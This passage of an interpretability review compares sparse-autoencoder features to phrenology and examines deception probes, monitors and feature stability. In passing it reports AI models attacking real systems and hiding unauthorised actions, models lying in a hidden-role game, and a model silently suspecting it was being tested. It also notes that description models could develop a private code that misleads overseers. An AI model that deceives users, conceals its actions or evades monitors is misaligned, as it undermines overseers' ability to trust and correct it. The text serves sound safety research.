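Some recent work suggests that models are easier to label than these critics expected. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire started the OpenAI project that labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. By its most generous measure, that project could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. (The estimate counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately.) He thinks researchers turned to sparse autoencoders too quickly, partly because they misread the early evidence for superposition.

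The percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. If every related topic counts as an offshoot of the main job, few neurons will count as having more than one. But his explanation, that neurons develop new uses from old ones during training, is one others can check. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might have called it a mixture of unrelated things.

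testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. The post suggests trying nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot, since researchers most need explanations for unfamiliar behaviour. It also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should help people predict what the model will do better than reading the prompt would.

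In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons are useful. They chose neurons based on the text that activated them and what the neurons contributed to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Unlike the classifiers, the neurons were not trained to detect harm, so their performance is evidence that the neurons' names describe something the models had already learned.

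None of this answers Smith's point about AlphaZero. Every neuron in a model could have a clear function even if the reason for a decision lay in how thousands of them interact. Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed across neurons. The new results make Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubt about human-understandable concepts less plausible, at least for what single neurons respond to. They also support Hu and colleagues, since researchers who had settled on dictionary features are again asking which unit to study.

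### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now puts more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, and into describing what models think at different levels of abstraction.

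A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, as the critics predicted, but most of Lindsey's reasons concern the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and the team has spent much of its recent effort trying to find out why.

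Smith's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by results. Judging a method by whether it detects bad behaviour avoids some arguments about labels, because researchers can test the detector on new cases.

Lindsey reports more success translating a model's activity into text. Earlier verbalisers only had to answer questions about an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, add a reconstruction step. One language model describes an activation in writing, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation as close as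 possible to the original.

This method replaces a fixed label for each direction with a new description of each activation, which can mention several things at once and qualify them. A vague description should make the activation harder to rebuild, so training should favor specific ones. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. The model that writes the descriptions and the model that rebuilds activations from them could in principle come to use words as a private code that a human reader would misunderstand.

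Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a model that researchers have made to misbehave, agents with these descriptions did better than agents without them. This is better evidence than Hendrycks and Hiscott had when they called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

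A monitor can be useful even if its descriptions are somewhat wrong, as long as it raises the alarm at the right times. Accurate descriptions matter much more in an investigation. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator who reports that a model knew it was breaking a rule is making a claim about the whole system, and a description that mentions rule-breaking is not enough to establish that claim.

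## Where the comparison with dictionary features fails

Some of the differences between a dictionary feature and one of Gall's organs make the warning from phrenology less serious, but at least two make it more serious.

### Directions and places

Gall claimed that every faculty has its own part of the brain, but a feature is a combination of neurons that other features also use, as Anthropic explains in a summary of its work on Claude 3 Sonnet.

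Suppose that a layer has two neurons, that "recipes" is the direction (0.6, 0.8), and that "French" is the direction (0.8, −0.6). A French recipe with strengths of 5 and 2 gives activations of (4.6, 2.8). Subtracting the recipe direction at its full strength leaves (1.6, −1.2), which is exactly "French" at strength 2. Switching off the first neuron instead leaves (0, 2.8), which changes both strengths, to about 2.2 and −1.7. Neither neuron is the recipe neuron, and an experimenter who could only cut out places, as Flourens did, could not remove recipes and leave French alone. (Real models have more features than neurons, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and subtracting one slightly changes others.)

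This rules out one of Gall's mistakes, but James's objection to the organ of philoprogenitiveness did not depend on the organ's location. Researchers can now argue about the angle of a feature's direction, as they used to argue about the borders of Broca's area.

Features also have a rough location, because researchers usually train a dictionary on one layer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study that Anthropic's summary describes, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used only the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They suspect that many features in large models span several layers, so a dictionary trained on one layer can't fully capture them.

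Because features are directions, researchers can measure how close they are to one another and check a feature's label against those of its neighbours. Near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Anthropic found features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and *Vertigo*, a Hitchcock film set in San Francisco. If the feature had been about suspension bridges, its neighbours would more likely have been about Brooklyn or civil engineering. The neighbours' labels come from the same procedure as the label they are used to check, so the evidence is not fully independent, but it would be a strange coincidence if they were all wrong and still all related to California.

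### Parts learned before anyone names them

Researchers name dictionary features only after an autoencoder has learned them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls this order "reverse engineering" and calls the opposite order, starting from a concept, "concept-based interpretability". Researchers produced the emotion vectors in Claude by starting from concepts, as most brain-scan studies do.

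The advantage of starting without a concept is clearest when the obvious concept is wrong. Researchers studying a small model of the board game Othello first assumed that it would represent whether each square held a black or a white piece. It actually represented whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Suppose the model adds a direction *d* for the mover's piece and subtracts it for the opponent's. A black piece then gives +*d* on Black's turns and −*d* on White's, which averages to about zero over a game. A white piece also averages to about zero, so subtracting one average from the other does not reveal *d*, although the model represents every piece on the board. *Scaling Monosemanticity* cites this case and points out that a dictionary would not have started from the wrong assumption.

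In one of the study's experiments, researchers told Claude to forget a word. Claude replied that it had, which was impossible because it could still read the word in the conversation. The researchers looked at which features were active just before the reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they fixed it at twice its highest observed strength, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Someone who had searched only for "lying" might never have looked at this feature. But raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer, so the experiment doesn't show that "conflict" is the best description of Claude's behavior.

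Templeton and colleagues also compared their features with directions made by subtraction, the method that produces the blobs on a brain scan. For a few concepts, they took the handful of prompts they had used to find a feature and subtracted the average activations on prompts unrelated to the concept from the average on related ones. They could not interpret any of these directions from the passages that activated them most, and most failed to steer the model as expected. This was a hard test for subtraction because it used so few prompts. Anthropic later built emotion vectors from 1,200 stories per emotion, and these steered Claude well.

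In practice, though, researchers often have a concept in mind before they name a feature. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which roughly 12 million were active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. That is too many labels for anyone to read, so Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with prompts about a topic they had already chosen. They sometimes had Claude write a set of examples, such as AIs pretending to be good, and kept the features that were active on all of them and inactive on a contrasting set. This is a functional localizer applied to features instead of voxels. A dictionary that large will contain a feature close in meaning to almost any word a researcher looks for, including most of Gall's 27 faculties.

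Vilas and colleagues add that researchers who start with the parts still rely heavily on a human observer to interpret them. The warning therefore applies less strongly to a whole dictionary than to a short published list of features about power-seeking, secrecy and deceit, which exists because someone searched for those words.

### Bridges and deception

Most feature labels name things a text can be about rather than powers of the mind. The features Anthropic describes are mainly of this kind, and include San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium, immunology, and function calls in computer programs. Readers don't generally take a feature for lithium to be a mental faculty.

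Labels like these are also easier to check. Two readers will nearly always agree on whether a passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model rate about 1,000 passages that activated the bridge feature, covering its full range of activation strengths. The strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge, and weaker ones included similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The feature was also active on mentions of the bridge in Japanese, Greek and Russian, and on photographs of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text. This is good evidence that the feature is about the bridge and not the letters in its name, which was the problem with "coffee" and "coffin".

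Critics worry about a different kind of label. *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists features for "biding time / hiding strength", "treacherous turns" and "secrecy". The passages that most activate the first are lines of dialogue in which an army is too weak to strike back or a character has waited years for revenge. Passages for "treacherous turns" include one about a company that changes its terms once a takeover is complete. On this evidence, the features are about topics, as the bridge feature is. The difference is in the labels, since "secrecy", unlike "lithium", can name either a subject that people write about or something that a model does.

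In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of label on the same model. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the villains and wins by hiding it. Each model received a transcript of the game so far, in which it was the secret leader and the other players were demanding to know which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, while a feature about secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

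In a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs, the researchers then turned down features labelled as deception in Llama 3.3 70B as far as the software allowed. The model, whose role was "Slugmaster", kept claiming to be a snail. Turning down features about bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. The comparison with bananas is also a little unfair, because a model that can't mention bananas can write about something else, while a model that couldn't lie would have had to reveal its role and probably lose the game. Still, the labels suggested a connection with lying, and the researchers didn't find one in any of their attempts.

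Another study of the same Llama model points the other way. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that the model scored 0.44 on a test of truthfulness when researchers suppressed features related to deception and role-play, and 0.20 when they amplified them. Much of this gap could come from amplification making the answers worse rather than suppression making them better. The study also used prompts that directed the model's attention to its own processing. After these prompts, suppressing the same features made the model claim to be conscious nearly every time, and amplifying them largely stopped such claims. Any conclusion from this result depends on the features' label far more than a conclusion about bridges does. The result suggests that the model's usual denials are insincere if the features stand for deception, but not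 if they stand for playing a role or for the kind of story in which people deceive each other.

### Categories learned from human writing

Gall had little reason to expect the brain to be organised according to German words for character traits. But a language model learns by predicting what people write, and people often write about liars, cowards and flatterers. To predict the next word of "He swore he had never met her, but that was a", it helps to distinguish a lie from a mistake. A model that represents deceit as people understand it will therefore make better predictions than one that doesn't.

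Templeton and colleagues themselves argue that they expected training to produce features for betrayal, sycophantic courtiers and killer robots, because a model's training data includes many stories about them. This weakens the comparison with phrenology. Someone who labels a feature "betrayal" has some reason to expect such a feature in the model, whereas Gall had no similar reason to expect an organ of theft in the brain.

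The same argument limits what finding such a feature can show. If every model trained on human writing should have a feature for betrayal, then a model that never deceives anyone is about as likely to have one as a model that often does. The Bayes factor is therefore close to 1, and finding the feature hardly changes the odds that the model is deceptive. *Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly advises readers not to revise their view of how dangerous models are just because such features exist.

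*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to discount what models report about their inner lives, which is that they learned from text full of people describing their own. For the same reason, if a model writes "I feel trapped" while a feature for being trapped is active, the feature does not by itself confirm the report. A model that had learned how people write about being trapped would produce both, whether or not it felt trapped.

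Human writing also doesn't show how a model does its work. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. People usually add and then subtract 12 if the total is too large. The network used a method based on waves, which amounts to turning numbers into angles and adding the angles. On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock, so the network never has to handle the total of 14. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect, and a labeller would have had trouble describing its parts with words like "carry" and "remainder".

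That network was trained on arithmetic rather than prose, so it doesn't show that language models use many such methods. But it does suggest that human words are a good guess for what a model represents about the people in a text, and a much poorer guess for the steps it uses to produce the next word.

### A feature that is active on a novel about a liar

A user asks a model to continue a novel in which Martin has lost the rent money at a casino and tells his wife he was working late. A feature labelled "deception" might have a strength of 0 while the couple eat dinner, 7 on the words "I was at the office", and 4 while she wonders whether to ring his boss. This activity is useful because the model can't write the next line well without tracking what Martin knows and his wife doesn't. But the user knows the scene is fiction, so nobody is deceiving the user.

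Deceit in a text and an attempt to mislead the user can occur separately or together:

| What the model writes | Is the text about deceit? | Is the model misleading the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's lie to his wife | Yes | No |
| A correct report that a program failed its tests | No | No |
| A false report that the program passed | No | Yes |
| A false report that the program passed, with a promise not to fake results | Yes | Yes |

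A feature for the topic of deceit should be active on Martin's lie and inactive on the plain false report. A feature for the model's own attempts to mislead people should do the opposite. The usual way of labelling features cannot distinguish these two features, because it uses passages that people wrote and the model only reads. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text that contained no conversations between a user and an assistant. That text may include thousands of lies like Martin's, but it has no example of Claude misleading a user.

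The model could use the same direction to represent lying in general and to plan a lie of its own, much as a person planning a lie draws on what they know about lying. When Templeton and colleagues set the secrecy feature to five times its highest observed strength, Claude wrote out a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. This shows that the direction can push the model towards deceit, but not that Claude relies on it when it misleads someone without such intervention. The researchers distinguish between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". Anthropic likewise says that a feature for flattery shows that Claude could be sycophantic, but not that it will be.

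Features that are active when a model discusses itself need the same care. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude questions such as "How do you feel?" and looked for features that were not active when they asked about the weather. They found features for ghosts and souls, for machines that become self-aware and threaten humanity, and for people who say they are fine but don't mean it. They point out that a model might need its emotion features to write that it has no emotions, and a feature for dangerous AI to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless.

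Fiction causes trouble even for detectors built to find deceptive intent. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes trained on pairs of instructions. The researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then give it the same unfinished sentence, such as "The blue whale is the". They leave out the last few tokens so the probe can't just check whether the statement is true. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received.

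The standard version of this probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. On one set of questions that pressured the model to lie about facts it knew, the probe scored 0.374, where guessing scores 0.5, so it tended to rate honest answers as *more* deceptive than dishonest ones. In one example, the model was told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company, but it gave a truthful answer about the 737 MAX, which the probe flagged as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may rate truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. If so, "departing from the assigned role" would be a better label for the probe in this case.

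They then trained separate probes for 16 kinds of deceit, including bluffing, forgery, evasion and white lies. The probe for giving in to pressure raised the score on the same questions to 0.697. When they generated test cases for each kind of deceit, the matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about three expected if the probes were interchangeable. Several probes gave nearly the same ratings, but the counterfeiting probe was quite distinct. "Deception" may therefore be, like "working memory", one label for several overlapping but different things.

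*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who hold false beliefs, and many failed to flag the falsehoods. All eight also failed at least one of three tests for misleading correlations. A fairer test is hard to build because researchers would need examples in which a model is definitely trying to deceive someone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the usual method, which puts a model in an invented situation that rewards lying, gives ambiguous results. The model may be trying to deceive someone, or it may be treating the prompt as a writing exercise with a dishonest main character.

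People can also think about lies without telling them, and a brain scan of someone reading about a character who lies might well resemble a scan of someone planning a lie. But an experimenter can tell the reader from the character. A language model produces both a character's words and its own answers by continuing a text, and the same feature can be active for either. Using a feature's label to make a claim about the whole model is therefore even riskier than using a brain region's label to make a claim about the whole person.

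### Full access to a microprocessor

Interpretability researchers can record every activation in a model and repeat an intervention as often as they like. Sharkey and colleagues describe this level of access as "simply not possible in biological systems". It should help a great deal, and in 2017 two neuroscientists tested how much this kind of access would help them.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check their results against how it actually works. They used a simulation that reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors, and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow to play the games, so they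 studied only how the games started up.

First they removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start:

| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None of the games affected | 1,565 |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 |
| One or two games stopped | 385 |

Some of the 385 transistors stopped only one game when removed, such as *Donkey Kong*, but no transistor on the chip is specific to a game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, which every kind of program can use. If one game needs to carry a digit while it starts up and another doesn't, removing a transistor that handles carrying will stop only the first. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might conclude that the damaged part was dedicated to one task, and would have cleaner evidence than any stroke could provide.

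Recording activity was also misleading. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, as a cell in the visual system might be, but none of those Jonas and Kording present has a direct role in setting that brightness.

Jonas and Kording also tried a method that resembles a dictionary, describing the activity of all the transistors as a sum of six patterns with non-negative strengths. They compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some matched the clock that keeps the chip in step, and another matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These labels were right, but Jonas and Kording learned very little from them about how the chip processes information. Six patterns are a much cruder description than a dictionary of millions of features, but the result shows that correct names and complete data can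 still fail to explain how a system works.

Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They had only three games to run, so they could not isolate one. Researchers who study language models have a large advantage here, more because they can write any prompt they like than because they can see inside the model.

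Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and set each active feature to zero in turn to see how much it contributed to "Sacramento". The five most important were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles, and the Los Angeles Lakers. They then asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, an answer that begins with "Boston". The features for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but those for California and Los Angeles hardly did. Changing the question therefore separated features that help produce "Sacramento" from features that help with anything about Bryant, but nobody ran an equivalent test on the *Donkey Kong* transistors.

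The experiment also shows that recording every feature's activity is not enough to identify the features that most affect the output. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects, and the California feature ranked 97th by activity. Hu and colleagues cite a similar finding in human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people classify the object. Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt a somewhat cherry-picked example, and they found no interesting intermediate steps for some other prompts. Full access to a model makes it much easier to discover that a label is wrong, but only if researchers choose prompts that would expose the error.

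### Features that change with the random seed

The amygdala existed before anyone connected it with fear, and it stayed the same when LeDoux revised his description of it. Neuroscientists who disagree about what it does can still dissect the same cluster of cells. A dictionary feature doesn't exist independently in this way, because it is partly a product of the autoencoder's training. If a second autoencoder lacks the feature, it is unclear what the label referred to.

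An autoencoder's directions start as random numbers set by a value called the *seed*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and kept the language model, the text and its order the same. They then paired the features of two dictionaries to make the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if both its direction and the rule for computing its strength had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

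By this standard, two dictionaries of about 32,000 entries for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose also trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, and about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, so the problem gets worse as researchers look for finer distinctions.

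Features with good labels did not always reappear in the second dictionary. One feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. The feature matched to it in the second dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and seemed to respond to bits of longer words, often in languages other than English. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

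In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and counted how often each feature had a close match in the other 95. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. This is more encouraging than the earlier results, though the two studies used different models and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the features' directions.

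Removing the unstable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features were also more often about spelling than meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

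The unstable features of one dictionary together covered much the same region of the activations as those of another, so they were not just noise. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in many different directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The dictionaries found the 80 almost every time. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each dictionary learned different directions within it. A name for one of those directions may therefore describe how one autoencoder happened to divide the plane.

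How many features are stable also depends on which type of autoencoder the researcher picks. These three had between 58 and 64 features active at a time:

| Type | How it limits the number of active features | Variation reproduced | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the sum of the strengths | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature | 88% | 62% | 3% |
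| TopK | Keeps only the 64 strongest | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Longer training helped only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable.

These figures are averages, and the features that matter most for safety may be less stable than average. In GPT-2, unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that rare or context-specific features vary the most between seeds. It recommends that researchers report stability along with reconstruction. A feature that responds to an AI system hiding its abilities is likely to be rare and context-specific. Anyone who plans to rely on such a feature should retrain the dictionary a few times with different seeds and check whether it reappears.

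This test can catch a problem that label scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score well, but hardly any features were stable. Gall had no comparable way to check whether an organ was a product of his method.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that recurred most often, and after a little extra training these reproduced the activations about as well as ordinary ones. But a feature can recur in every run and still describe the model poorly. All the runs share the same training rule, so they could all learn "red circle" instead of "red" and "circle", the error Smith described.
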